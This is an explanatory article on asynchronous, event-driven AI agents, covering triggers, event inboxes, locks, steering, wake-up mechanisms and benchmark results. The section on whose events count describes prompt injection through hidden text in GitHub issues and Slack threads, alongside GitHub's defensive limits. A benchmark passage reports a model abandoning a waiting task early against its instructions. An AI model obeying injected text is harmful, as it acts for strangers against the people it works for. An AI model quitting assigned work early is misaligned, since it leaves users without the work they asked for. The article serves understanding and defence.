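# AI agents that work asynchronously over hours or days: triggers, saved state, simulated time and human oversight

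## What an asynchronous, event-driven agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Most people use agents in a chat window, where they type a request and wait for the answer. An asynchronous, event-driven agent can start work without a typed request, for example when a test fails or a timer goes off, and nobody has to wait while it runs. It may work on one task for a few minutes on Monday and a few more on Thursday, with nothing happening in between.

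### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it can't open a file or send a message, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out actions for it and keeps a record between calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, and control then returns to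 the user. A single request can take hundreds of rounds.

Each call repeats what came before, so the prompt keeps growing. The context window is the most text, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call, and the record of a long task can easily exceed it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted service for agents, therefore treats the session as separate from the context window. The session is a log of everything that happened. The harness adds to this log but never changes what is already there, and for each call it selects the part to send to the model. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair (H, M), a harness and a model, which is useful because neither can complete a task without the other.

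Between calls, the model does nothing. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) points out that "always on" describes the user's experience, while the agent is idle nearly all the time. When an event arrives, a session opens, the loop runs, and the harness saves whatever later work will need. A run is the period from when the agent wakes until it goes idle again. "Asleep" means only that the harness is not calling the model, so a sleeping agent uses no tokens, the small units of text in which providers count a model's work.

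### Who waits, and what starts the work

People use "asynchronous agent" loosely. Sarangmath (2026), in *What Is an Async Agent, Really?*, collects three common meanings (an agent that runs for a long time, one that runs in the cloud, and one that an event starts) and finds problems with each. Adding a pause to a fast agent would not make it asynchronous, and neither would moving it to a rented machine. Sarangmath borrows a definition from programming, where a function is asynchronous relative to its caller if the caller does not wait for the result. The same agent can therefore be synchronous while its user sits waiting for it and asynchronous when the user leaves it running and goes to lunch.

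The programmer Simon Willison describes asynchronous coding agents as "fire-and-forget". The user sets a task, the agent works on it on a server, and then it files a pull request, a proposed code change for someone to review. In *All your agents are going async*, zknill notes that a simple chatbot works only while one web connection stays open, whereas a background agent may finish five minutes after its caller has disconnected, with no connection left to carry the result.

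Sarangmath proposes reserving the term for agents that manage other agents, but this would leave the simpler, more common case without a name. It seems better to keep treating "asynchronous" as a relation between two parties and to specify each time which one does not wait for the other. In OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, the model does not wait for a slow tool, while in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the surrounding world does not wait for the agent. When the parties are not specified, "asynchronous" means that the requester does not wait for the agent.

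An agent is event-driven if events other than a human message, such as an alert from another program or the end of a background job, can also start a run. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, gave an early statement of the idea in *Introducing ambient agents*, writing that human messages should not be the only trigger.

An agent can be asynchronous without being event-driven, or event-driven without being asynchronous. If a developer gives a coding agent a task, goes to lunch and comes back to a finished pull request, the agent worked asynchronously, but a prompt started it rather than an event. If a company's release system calls an agent whenever a programmer submits new code and holds the release until the agent reports back, the agent is event-driven but not asynchronous, because the release system waits for it to finish.

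### A task of 72 hours and 40 minutes

In an invented example, a company's invoices show the wrong date for customers abroad, and someone assigns the issue to an agent on Monday at 16:00. The agent finds the faulty code but cannot tell whether invoices should follow the customer's time zone or the company's, so it asks. A developer answers on Tuesday morning. The agent completes the fix and requests approval to release it, which a manager gives on Thursday afternoon.

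| When | What happens | Active | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00–16:20 | First run: finds the fault, ends with a question | 20 min | |
| Monday 16:20–Tuesday 10:00 | Waits for the answer | | 17 h 40 min |
| Tuesday 10:00–10:15 | Second run: completes the fix, requests approval | 15 min | |
| Tuesday 10:15–Thursday 15:55 | Waits for the approval | | 53 h 40 min |
| Thursday 15:55–16:00 | Third run: releases the fix | 5 min | |
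| Total | 72 hours | 40 min | 71 h 20 min |

How long did this agent work? At least four answers are possible, and writers on agents often take one for another.

The calendar span is 72 hours, which determines how much the world can change before the task ends and how long the saved state must last. The active time is 40 minutes, or 0.9% of the span, and accounts for most of the computing cost. Active time includes the time tools take to run while the agent stays in its loop. If the agent had started a two-hour test suite and waited in its loop for the results, those two hours would count, even though the model would have produced no text.

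The unattended stretch depends on the timetable and on how much of the work people review, which the table doesn't show. If the developer reads the agent's work on Tuesday before answering, the longest stretch of unreviewed work is 20 minutes. If the developer only answers the question, 35 minutes of unreviewed active time have built up by the time the manager opens the request. If the manager also approves without opening the change, all 40 minutes go unreviewed.

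Task length can also be measured by the time a skilled person would need, which is the basis of the widely quoted "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the research organisation METR, explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the test tasks and that METR averages the times of their successful attempts. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human duration. The 50% time horizon is the human duration at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon need not work for two hours, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and warns that the estimates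 are loose. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, the estimate was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Neither the 72 hours nor the 40 minutes shows whether the invoice fix would have taken a good developer one hour or six. A long time horizon is also no evidence that an agent copes well with a colleague who replies the next morning, because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions from the start.

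The term "long-running" blurs these durations further. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes its use for planning over many dependent steps, for a process that stays up for hours or days, and for an agent whose memory and identity persist beyond any single task. The invoice task fits none of these neatly because it involves little work and a lot of waiting.

### The ordinary training episode

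Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One bounded attempt is an episode. In the basic loop described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment gives the agent a state S<sub>t</sub> at step t, the agent selects an action A<sub>t</sub>, and the environment responds with a reward R<sub>t+1</sub> and moves to a new state S<sub>t+1</sub>. The subscript counts steps and does not record how long each one lasts.

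In the usual version the world also stands still while the agent chooses. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this turn-based interaction and write the probability of moving from one state to the next as

κ(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) = ∫ p(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a) π(a | s<sub>t</sub>) da

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action a, and p describes how the world responds. Both factors contain the same s<sub>t</sub>, so the action takes effect in exactly the state for which the agent chose it. In their real-time alternative, the world moves on by one step while the agent is choosing, so each action takes effect one step late. When they ran a standard learning algorithm on simulated control tasks under this rule, its performance deteriorated. A one-step lag in a simulator is very different from a reply that takes 17 hours, so the experiment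 doesn't show how large the effect would be for language models. Their mathematical result is more directly relevant. They prove that a real-time problem can always be recast as a turn-based one by counting the pending action as part of the state. The formalism can therefore represent delay, and an environment has no delay because its designer chose to leave it out.

Training setups for language model agents commonly make that choice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, alternates model calls and tool calls until the model gives a final response without a tool call, a budget or length limit runs out, or an error occurs. A verifier program or a second model then scores the attempt, and the system destroys the sandbox, the isolated virtual machine in which the agent worked. Under these rules the invoice task would end at 16:20 on Monday, because the agent's question contains no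 tool call and would count as its final response. The half-finished fix would be deleted with the virtual machine. A designer can avoid this by making "ask the developer" a tool, but the agent then receives the answer as its next observation, as if the developer had been available all along.

An episode of this sort leaves out most of what fills the 72 hours:

- Idle gaps shrink to nothing, because the next observation follows directly on each action.
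- Replies are never late. The agent never has a question outstanding, and so never has to choose between waiting, asking again and getting on with something else.
- Restarts do not occur. One machine lasts from beginning to end, and the agent need not leave notes for a later run that begins with an empty context window.
- Nothing happens that the agent did not cause. On the Wednesday of the example a colleague might edit the invoice code or close the issue; in a world that changes only when the agent acts, neither is possible.

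In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) also criticize existing training systems for omitting session boundaries, persistent memory and asynchronous events. Froger and colleagues report that most agent benchmarks change only when the agent acts. *GPTNT* (2026), a test in which two models defuse a simulated bomb together, describes waiting for the model as the common protocol. All three works introduce an alternative, which gives the researchers a reason to stress what existing systems lack. *Rufus-Air* does not have that incentive, and it sets out the same procedure that the other three object to.

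Jin and colleagues add time to the definition of the task. They describe the state of the world as a function E(t) of continuous time, which changes whether or not the agent is watching. The agent acts at moments t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on within a span from 0 to T. The score depends on each result and when the agent delivers it, so an alert that is valuable at noon can be worthless an hour later.

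### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer types a request at 22:00 and goes to bed, and the agent works without a pause until 06:00. This is asynchronous, since nobody waits, but it is not event-driven. The calendar span and active time are both eight hours, and the unattended stretch may be just as long, twelve times the active time of the invoice task. Jin and colleagues call agents that work non-stop "long-running" and those that act intermittently over days or months "long-lived". The overnight agent may well overflow its context window, so it also needs a way to preserve state. It doesn't have to handle late replies, because it never stops to ask for input.

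A script that starts at 02:00 every night, sends the day's error log to a model and emails the summary seems clearly event-driven, because a timer starts it and nobody waits for it. It is less clear that the script is an agent. Sarangmath adopts the definition of an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop, and this script calls the model once and feeds nothing back. Sarangmath also remarks that a timer can start any program without changing what sort of program it is. Jin and colleagues are more permissive and accept a fixed sequence of model calls as a solution to their tasks. On either view, if the script keeps nothing from one night to the next, a month of runs is thirty separate tasks of a minute each rather than one month-long task.

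The chat that a user resumes after a week is neither asynchronous nor event-driven, because the user waited for each answer and started each run with a prompt. It has one session and two runs, separated by seven idle days. Like the invoice task, it resumes earlier work. When the user writes again, the harness sends the earlier conversation along with the new message, as Bolin describes for Codex. If the files under discussion have changed during the week, the old messages are out of date, and nothing in the prompt shows the change until someone mentions it or a tool call reveals it.

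## How events start and interrupt work

The invoice task begins when someone assigns an issue to an agent. GitHub, where many companies keep their code and lists of known bugs, sells an agent that works this way, now called Copilot cloud agent (Copilot coding agent in announcements from 2025). Users trigger it by selecting it from the list of people who can take on an issue. GitHub labels this feature a public preview. It also offers a preview in which developers can assign issues to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in the same way.

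### From an assigned issue to a pull request

When someone assigns an issue, GitHub sends the agent the issue's title and description, the existing comments and any extra instructions from that person. The agent does not receive comments added to the issue later.

Next, a temporary development environment starts on GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs. A firewall limits which outside addresses the agent can contact. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code's history that leaves the main version untouched. It edits files, runs tests, opens a pull request and asks the person who assigned the issue to review it. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task gets exactly one pull request, and no session can last longer than 59 minutes. When the session ends, the environment disappears, as GitHub's *Application card* explains. (A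 "session" in GitHub's usage is closer to what the invoice example calls a run, since each new stretch of work counts as a new one.)

A reviewer who wants changes can start another session by mentioning @copilot in a comment on the pull request, and an eyes emoji on the comment shows that work has begun. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025) announces that new sessions now carry over context from earlier ones, so the agent no longer has to re-explore the same files.

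The invoice task would fit these limits because each of its runs is short, but the developer who leaves an agent working from 22:00 to 06:00 would have to split the job up. The invoice task could still easily go wrong on Tuesday morning, when the developer answers the agent's question. The answer has to go on the pull request and mention @copilot. If the developer posts it under the original issue, where the discussion started, the agent never receives it and would seem to be ignoring a clear instruction.

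### Starts from chat, timers and other programs

In the workplace chat service Slack, a user can mention @GitHub in a thread to ask GitHub's Copilot agent for a fix. GitHub's *Work with Copilot coding agent in Slack* announced the feature in 2025. In August 2026, GitHub released a fuller version as a public preview for business customers (GitHub, 2026). This version can open a separate channel for the task, where teammates can follow the agent's plan, redirect it or stop it. GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack* now lists the integration for all paid plans.

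GitHub's "automations" let a user write a prompt once and choose when it runs, so work can start without a new request each time. In June, GitHub introduced hourly, daily and weekly schedules, along with runs that start when someone opens an issue or opens or updates a pull request (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). In August, it added runs that start when a comment contains a phrase the user has set (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). Such a comment on an issue can start an agent with the automation's own prompt, but it doesn't deliver an answer to an agent that is waiting for one.

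Anthropic launched a similar feature for its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026 as a research preview called "routines" (Anthropic, *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, 2026). It now calls them "scheduled tasks", which is confusing because they don't need a schedule. A task can also start when another program sends a request to its web address, or when something happens on GitHub, such as a new release.

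A team that builds its own agent can connect it to other services through webhooks, which are messages that a service sends automatically to a web address when a certain event occurs. Timers, including ones the agent sets for itself, are another source of events.

### Why events go through an inbox

Anthropic warns against having a webhook start an agent run directly for each incoming message. This is the simplest design, but two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and an event may be permanently lost if the program crashes.

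Direct calls also take too long, because a webhook has to be acknowledged quickly. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks*, in an edition for companies that host GitHub on their own servers, gives the receiver 30 seconds, after which GitHub closes the connection and counts the delivery as a failure. The first invoice run takes 20 minutes. If the receiving program replied only at the end, the agent would spend most of that time working on an event GitHub had already recorded as undelivered. If the receiving server is down, its owner has to arrange for GitHub to send the missed messages again.

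Anthropic's alternative is an event inbox. In its simplest form, a handler writes each incoming event to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background program called a worker reads the list and starts the agent. The handler can acknowledge each event as soon as it has stored it. If the agent then crashes, the event is still in the list.

The inbox also records each event's status, such as waiting, claimed or done. If a worker claims an event and then stops running, the event would stay claimed forever, so the claim needs a time limit. The technical blog The Typical Set describes a lease, which is a temporary reservation that the worker keeps renewing while it is running. If the renewals stop, the lease expires and another worker takes over the event.

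This protects against lost events but can cause repeated work. For example, a worker's agent might finish a fix and upload it, and the worker might crash just before marking the event as done. When the lease runs out, a second worker starts the same job. Marking the event as done before starting would prevent the repeat, but a crash partway through would lose the event. The worker could avoid both problems only by saving the mark and the work in a single step, which it can't do when the work is an email or a change on another company's server. Designers who would rather repeat an event than lose it choose at-least-once delivery, in which the system hands over every event one or more times.

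Duplicates therefore need handling, and they come from different places:

- The same message arrives twice. GitHub gives each delivery an identifier and reuses it when it sends the message again, so the handler can discard any event whose identifier is already in the table.
- The message arrives once, but a crash makes the work run twice. Identifiers don't help here. The new run has to find out what the old one completed, and The Typical Set recommends inspecting the code's history on startup.
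- Different messages concern the same problem. If two customers report the wrong invoice date, the company gets two issues with two identifiers. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, a developer can attach a search to a trigger and skip the run if the search finds a match, as GitHub's *Triggers* explains. A daily report can be skipped this way if yesterday's is still open.

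The list shows events in the order they arrived, which may differ from the order in which people wrote them, because a message that fails and is resent arrives late. This can matter a great deal within one task. If someone writes "use the company's time zone" and then "sorry, the customer's", an agent that receives the messages in reverse may use the wrong time zone. Order hardly matters between unrelated tasks, so a sensible design keeps events in order within each task and lets different tasks run in parallel.

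Each task has its own lock. Before starting a run on an issue, a worker takes that issue's lock, and no other worker can start a run on it until the first one releases the lock. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's *Concurrency Control* groups runs by workflow name and issue number, so this grouping doesn't make runs on different issues wait for each other. Unrelated tasks may still have to wait because a second default limit, meant to save resources, allows only one agent job at a time for each AI engine.

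### Two comments, one second apart

Suppose the company has built its own invoice agent, and comments on the issue do reach it. On Tuesday at 10:00:00 the developer answers the agent's question by telling it to use the customer's time zone. One second later an accountant adds that invoices already sent must not change.

If each comment called the agent directly, two runs would start, the first before the accountant had commented. Both would edit the same code for about 15 minutes. Depending on how the agents save their work, one might overwrite the other's changes, or the company might get two competing pull requests, one of which changes old invoices.

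With an inbox and a lock, the same morning looks like this:

| Time | What happens | Developer's comment | Accountant's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The handler stores the developer's comment. A worker claims it and locks the issue. | Claimed | |
| 10:00:01 | The handler stores the accountant's comment. No worker can start on it. | Claimed | Waiting |
| 10:00:05 | The sender delivers the developer's comment again. The handler discards the copy. | Claimed | Waiting |
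| 10:15:00 | The first run ends, and the worker releases the lock. | Done | Waiting |
| 10:15:01 | A worker claims the accountant's comment and locks the issue. | Done | Claimed |

The agent has spent 15 minutes working from half of its instructions and now needs another run to repair the result, even though no event was lost and no runs competed.

The table also doesn't show which comments the agent read in the first run. The harness may have given the model only the developer's comment. But if the agent opened the whole issue at 10:00:20 to check the details, it also read the accountant's comment and may have followed both. If it did, the run at 10:15 would start with an instruction the agent had already carried out. It is safer to treat an event only as a sign that the issue has changed. The agent can then read the current issue at the start of each run and stop early if nothing remains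 to be done.

Waiting a few seconds before starting would also help, and the delay is negligible in a task that lasts 72 hours. OpenClaw, an agent that people can reach through chat, has a "collect" mode that waits for a short quiet period and then combines messages queued during a run into one later turn. GitHub advises reviewers to do some of this themselves by submitting their comments as a batch. Neither method helps if the accountant takes five minutes to write the comment.

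### When an event arrives during a run

If the accountant's comment arrives at 10:05, while the agent is working on the fix, the harness can hold the comment until the run ends, pass it to the model at the next step, stop the run, or start another run in parallel.

The Copilot SDK, GitHub's toolkit for building applications on Copilot, holds the comment by default. Messages wait in order of arrival, and each gets its own full turn. GitHub recommends this for most messages because it is predictable and doesn't disturb work in progress. The risk is that the agent reads a message too late. On Tuesday the delay would waste some work, but on Thursday, while the agent is releasing the fix, it wouldn't read a queued "stop" until after the release.

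Passing the message on at the next step is usually called steering. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the harness first has to finish the tool calls that the model has requested, so that each result stays with its request. It then adds the new message just before the next model call. A steering message can therefore wait up to two hours if the agent is running a two-hour test suite. If the turn ends before the message is delivered, the Copilot SDK moves the message to the front of the queue.

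Steering suits the accountant's comment well because it corrects the current work without throwing it away. However, GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests starting over when the direction changes a lot. The default varies between products, but OpenClaw and Replit, a service for building software with an agent, both steer where they can. Steering makes sense for an application whose users mostly send corrections, while a queue is better for one that receives a stream of separate requests.

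Interrupting is right when the new event makes the current work pointless. GitHub Agentic Workflows cancels a run on a pull request when someone adds new commits (saved sets of code changes), but lets runs on issues finish. This seems a good rule, because a review of code that no longer exists is useless, whereas a new comment on an issue often adds to the earlier ones. OpenClaw's interrupt mode stops the run and starts on the newest message. That would be a mistake in the invoice task, because "don't change the old invoices" adds to the developer's instruction and doesn't replace it. Stopping a run also doesn't undo what the agent has done. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, commits that the agent has already uploaded remain when a user stops a Copilot session. A harness also can't take back an email that the agent has sent.

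A second run makes sense for a separate request. In Slack threads, the coding tool Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, used the wording of a mention to decide whether to start one. According to Cursor, a plain mention in a thread with an existing agent gave that agent another instruction, while a mention followed by the word "agent" launched a new one. If both agents then change the same code, their runs compete in the way the lock was meant to prevent.

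Different events need different settings. "Also update the help page" can wait, "leave the old invoices alone" should reach the model soon, and "we are dropping this feature" should stop the run. If the application allows it, the person sending a message can choose among these settings. For events no person sends, such as a failed build or a timer, a developer has to decide in advance how the harness treats each type.

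### Whose events count

In OpenClaw's example, four users write while the agent is running a tool. By default, the model receives all four messages together, in order of arrival and labelled with their senders. The harness does not rank them, so if two users disagree, the model has to decide whom to follow.

Assigned issues raise the same problem. In a post on its security principles, GitHub asks who issued the directive when one person assigns the agent an issue that another person may have filed. On a public project, almost anyone could have filed it. An issue or message both starts the agent and gives the model text to read, and permission to do one need not include permission to do the other.

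Products mostly restrict who can wake an agent. Copilot cloud agent responds only to comments from people with write access (permission to change the code). In Slack, a user needs write access to every code repository in a session to start or steer it. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, automations ignore events from people without write access by default, but a setting can lift this restriction.

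The system also needs a rule for events that the agent itself causes. An agent that wakes at every new comment on an issue will wake itself if it comments there. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, comments and issues created by the workflow's own account do not start further workflows. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes this rule as protection against infinite loops.

A timer has no sender whose permissions the harness could check, so the authority has to come from whoever set it up. GitHub attributes an automation's code to the user who created the automation, bills that user and does not let them approve the resulting pull request. For requests made in Slack, the agent acts with the user's own permissions in a direct message, but creates pull requests under the app's identity in a shared channel. Because those pull requests have no human author, GitHub by default requires one more approval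 in repositories that already require at least one.

These rules can also block useful comments. The accountant knows more about invoices than the developer does but probably doesn't have write access to the code, so on GitHub the comment about old invoices wouldn't trigger an agent. Someone with access would have to notice the comment and pass it on.

Restricting who can wake the agent does not restrict whose text it reads. When a developer assigns it an issue, the agent receives the existing comments, regardless of who wrote them. In Slack, the whole thread becomes context, so people who may not start a session can still influence it by posting there. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a flaw, since fixed, that let attackers use hidden text in a GitHub issue to take control of a Copilot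 agent. Even an event from a trusted program can include a stranger's words, for instance when an error log contains text that a customer typed into a form.

GitHub therefore also limits what the agent can do after it starts, no matter whose text it has read. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists several of these limits: the agent cannot push changes to the main branch, automated workflows do not run on its code by default until someone with write access allows them, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it. If a stranger's comment did mislead the invoice agent, a reviewer would still have to approve the bad change, which gives some protection as long as the reviewer reads the pull request.

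## How an agent decides when to wake

An inbox helps only if something delivers the event to it. GitHub sends a message when a developer comments, but many websites send nothing when a page changes. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to release an order once a supplier's portal shows that the goods have passed inspection. The agent can learn the status only by logging in, so it can act two days late even if it remembers the instruction perfectly.

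### Four ways to wake

By 16:20 on Monday the invoice agent has asked its question and has nothing left to do. Four mechanisms could start its next run:

- With a notification, another system reports the event and the harness wakes the agent in response.
- With a sleep tool, the model names a duration or a time, such as 09:00 the next day, and the harness calls the model again then.
- A watcher is a small program that looks at the outside world every few minutes and calls the model only if some condition holds, for instance that the issue has a new comment.
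- A recurring schedule wakes the agent at fixed times, whether or not anything has happened. Programmers often call this cron, after the Unix program that runs jobs at set times.

A notification is the only one of these that needs no checking, but it can be missed. If the developer answers just before the harness registers that the agent is waiting, no later event will wake the agent. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) call this a lost wakeup in *The Agent Board*, which describes their own company's product, a shared task list on which agents can wait for each other and for outside systems. The product has a rule to prevent lost wakeups. Agents write what they are waiting for in ordinary prose, and another agent matches incoming events to these descriptions. In a small simulated pilot, the matching agent caused no false wakes but missed 3.6% of the wakes it should have sent, each of which would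 leave an agent asleep if it had no other way to wake.

Existing agents often combine triggers. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which examines the code of open-source agents, describes one with a heartbeat, a recurring timer that prompts the agent to look for something to do. Activity resets the timer, and scheduled tasks can wake the agent separately. Another agent, Letta Code, lets the model save a prompt for a later turn and supports recurring schedules.

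### What checking costs

Suppose an agent checks every D hours over a span of T hours, and each check costs c dollars. It makes T/D checks, which cost cT/D. Suppose also that n events matter during the span, and that every hour of delay in noticing one of them costs d dollars. If an event is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, the agent notices it D/2 hours late on average, so the delays cost ndD/2. The total is

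C(D) = cT/D + ndD/2

Short intervals make the first term large and long intervals the second. The slope of the curve, −cT/D² + nd/2, is zero at

D* = √(2cT/(nd))

At this interval the agent spends as much on checks as it loses through delay, and the total is √(2cTnd).

The invoice task has T = 72 and n = 2 (the answer and the approval). With illustrative prices of c = $0.20 and d = $2, the best interval is about 2.7 hours and the total cost is about $10.70.

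| How the agent wakes | Model calls | Cost of calls | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every hour | 72 | $14.40 | $2.00 | $16.40 |
| Checks every 2.7 hours | about 27 | $5.33 | $5.40 | $10.73 |
| Checks once a day | 3 | $0.60 | $48.00 | $48.60 |
| Watcher looks every 5 minutes | 2 | $0.40 | $0.17 | $0.57 |
| Notification of each event | 2 | $0.40 | $0 | $0.40 |

The watcher row assumes that the program costs nothing to run and never raises a false alarm. Each false alarm would add 20 cents. Notification is cheapest, but a good watcher costs at most 17 cents more. Doubling or halving the best interval between checks raises the total cost by only 25%, so a rough guess is good enough, though checking once a day is far outside that range.

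The formula assumes that every check costs the same, which is doubtful because the price depends on how long ago the last check was and how much text earlier checks have added. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that rereading old context at every model call is the largest cost in real agent sessions. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading a history of 100,000 tokens costs about 1 cent from the cache and 22 cents without it. The assumed 20 cents is therefore realistic for an agent that wakes after hours with a long history and an expired cache. In another simulated pilot by Hunt and colleagues, the cost of naive polling (calling the model at every check) rose about 165-fold when the wait grew 144-fold, from 10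 minutes to 24 hours. The cost of waiting on the board, their own product, stayed flat, but a plain watcher script was cheaper still.

The assumption that events can come at any time is also wrong for most human replies, since developers rarely answer at 03:00. *RASC* (2026), a paper on controlling smart devices, works out the expected delay when the likely timing is known. If p(t) is the probability density of the event's time and the k checks take place at L<sub>1</sub> to L<sub>k</sub>, with L<sub>0</sub> = 0, the expected delay is

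Q = Σ L<sub>i</sub> ∫<sub>L<sub>i−1</sub></sub><sup>L<sub>i</sub></sup> p(t) dt − ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>L<sub>k</sub></sup> t p(t) dt

The sum is the average time of the check that detects the event, and the last integral is the average time of the event. Suppose the developer is certain to answer between 09:00 and 11:00 on Tuesday, with every moment equally likely. Four checks spread evenly from Monday 16:20 would come at 21:00, 01:40, 06:20 and 11:00. Only the last could find the answer, on average an hour after it arrived. Four checks at half-hour intervals from 09:30 would find it after 15 minutes on average.

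The harm from delay may also not grow steadily. If a manager's approval expires at 18:00, noticing it at 17:59 does little harm, but by 18:01 the agent can no longer use it. The deadline then sets the longest safe interval, whatever the formula gives.

### Sleeping or watching

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models given a sleep tool choose sensible intervals. It has 100 tasks in ten imitation web applications, including an email service, a calendar and a share-trading site. Scripted events change the pages while the agent waits. For example, one task asks the agent to apply for a job if a new listing mentions a particular software package. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still waiting at the end.

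Some agents had a sleep tool. Others had `wait_for`, a watcher built into the harness, to which the model gives a condition in plain language and a time limit. The tool compares the page with its earlier state about once a second and asks the model only about changes it has not already judged. Maldaner and colleagues first gave the tasks a limit of 10 minutes, then slowed the events down so that a task could take 40. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested, produced these results:

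| GPT-5.4 | Sleep, 10 min | `wait_for`, 10 min | Sleep, 40 min | `wait_for`, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 100 | 68 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 s | 52 s | 39 s | 55 s |

The agents with a sleep tool often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all. When the tasks became four times as long, these agents cost four times as much, as the term cT/D predicts for a fixed interval. In the 40-minute tasks they reacted 16 seconds sooner and cost $4.17 more, which would be worthwhile only if an hour's delay cost more than $900.

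Agents that used the sleep tool also gave up too early. GPT-5.4 sometimes ended a task by reporting that it had found nothing, although its instructions were to keep looking. On the tasks where the awaited event never happened, it succeeded 70% of the time with the sleep tool and 95% with the watcher.

The watcher did worse than sleeping on tasks where the agent has to act to get the information, for instance by opening each chat to look for an attachment. It works by comparing versions of a page, so it can't react to something the page doesn't show. GPT-5.4 completed 50% of these tasks with `wait_for` and 60% with sleep. For the two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, the choice of tool hardly affected the success rate, but sleeping cost about twice as much.

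### Weeks of replayed news and markets

A 40-minute wait is short compared with the invoice agent's 53-hour wait for approval. *ReLiveGym*, an environment that Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, replays two to nine weeks of real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts on a simulated clock that moves only when the agent waits. They ran eight inexpensive models through eight tasks, usually with a budget of about $20 a run, and repeated each combination of model and mechanism three to six times.

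In the sleep condition, the model chose each waking time. In the watcher condition, it wrote Python programs that could look for news or prices and hand control back to it. In the cron condition, it woke on a schedule that Jin and colleagues set for the task, such as every six hours for market news. It could add wake-ups to this schedule but not remove any. The comparison is therefore partly between the model's judgement and a sensible minimum schedule that people chose in advance.

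The table gives the eight models' average score under each mechanism, calculated from the results Jin and colleagues report. A perfect score is 100. In the forecasting task, always predicting the average outcome scores zero, and worse forecasts score below zero.

| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Cron | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a sudden move in a prediction market before it starts | 10 | 9 | 12 | 17 (GPT-5.6 terra, cron) |
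| Keep up-to-date forecasts on 60 questions | −7 | −3 | −20 | 34 (GPT-5.6 terra, watcher) |
| Report, once only, that the news has settled a question | 9 | 10 | 10 | 20 (GPT-5.6 luna, sleep) |
| Pick Reddit posts that will become popular | 33 | 34 | 27 | 65 (GPT-5.6 terra, watcher) |
| Send a digest of popular posts every day | 92 | 92 | 99 | 100 (several) |
| Report three market prices every hour | 68 | 88 | 85 | 100 (several, watcher) |
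| Enter company filings in a web application before the next market opening | 28 | 50 | 55 | 85 (Qwen3.7-plus, cron) |
| Protect each trade within two hours and answer margin calls within four | 54 | 47 | 63 | 90 (Qwen3.7-plus, sleep) |

No mechanism works best for every task. Cron does well on regular duties, where the task makes the right schedule obvious. It does worst in forecasting, which Jin and colleagues attribute to too many wake-ups. In their account, agents pushed their probabilities further towards yes or no at each wake-up and ended up confidently wrong. The formula leaves out this kind of harm because it counts only the money wasted on an unnecessary check. Across all the combinations, model spending had almost no correlation with the score.

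The averages also hide differences between models. On the trading duties, Jin and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for cron over sleep, but four of the eight models averaged higher with sleep. Cron's lead comes mainly from Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged 29 with sleep and 74 with cron, and DeepSeek-V4-flash, which averaged 40 with sleep and 85 with cron.

Watchers worked best when a program could do the whole job. Gemini-3.5-flash-lite scored 57 on the hourly prices with sleep and 37 with cron, but almost 100 when it wrote a program that fetched and reported the prices without calling the model. GPT-5.6 luna spent about one cent on the model for the whole fortnight this way, compared with $6.96 with cron. However, its watcher runs averaged only 74, while its cron runs averaged 99. A faulty program repeats its mistake every hour, and the agent has no chance to notice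 because the model isn't called.

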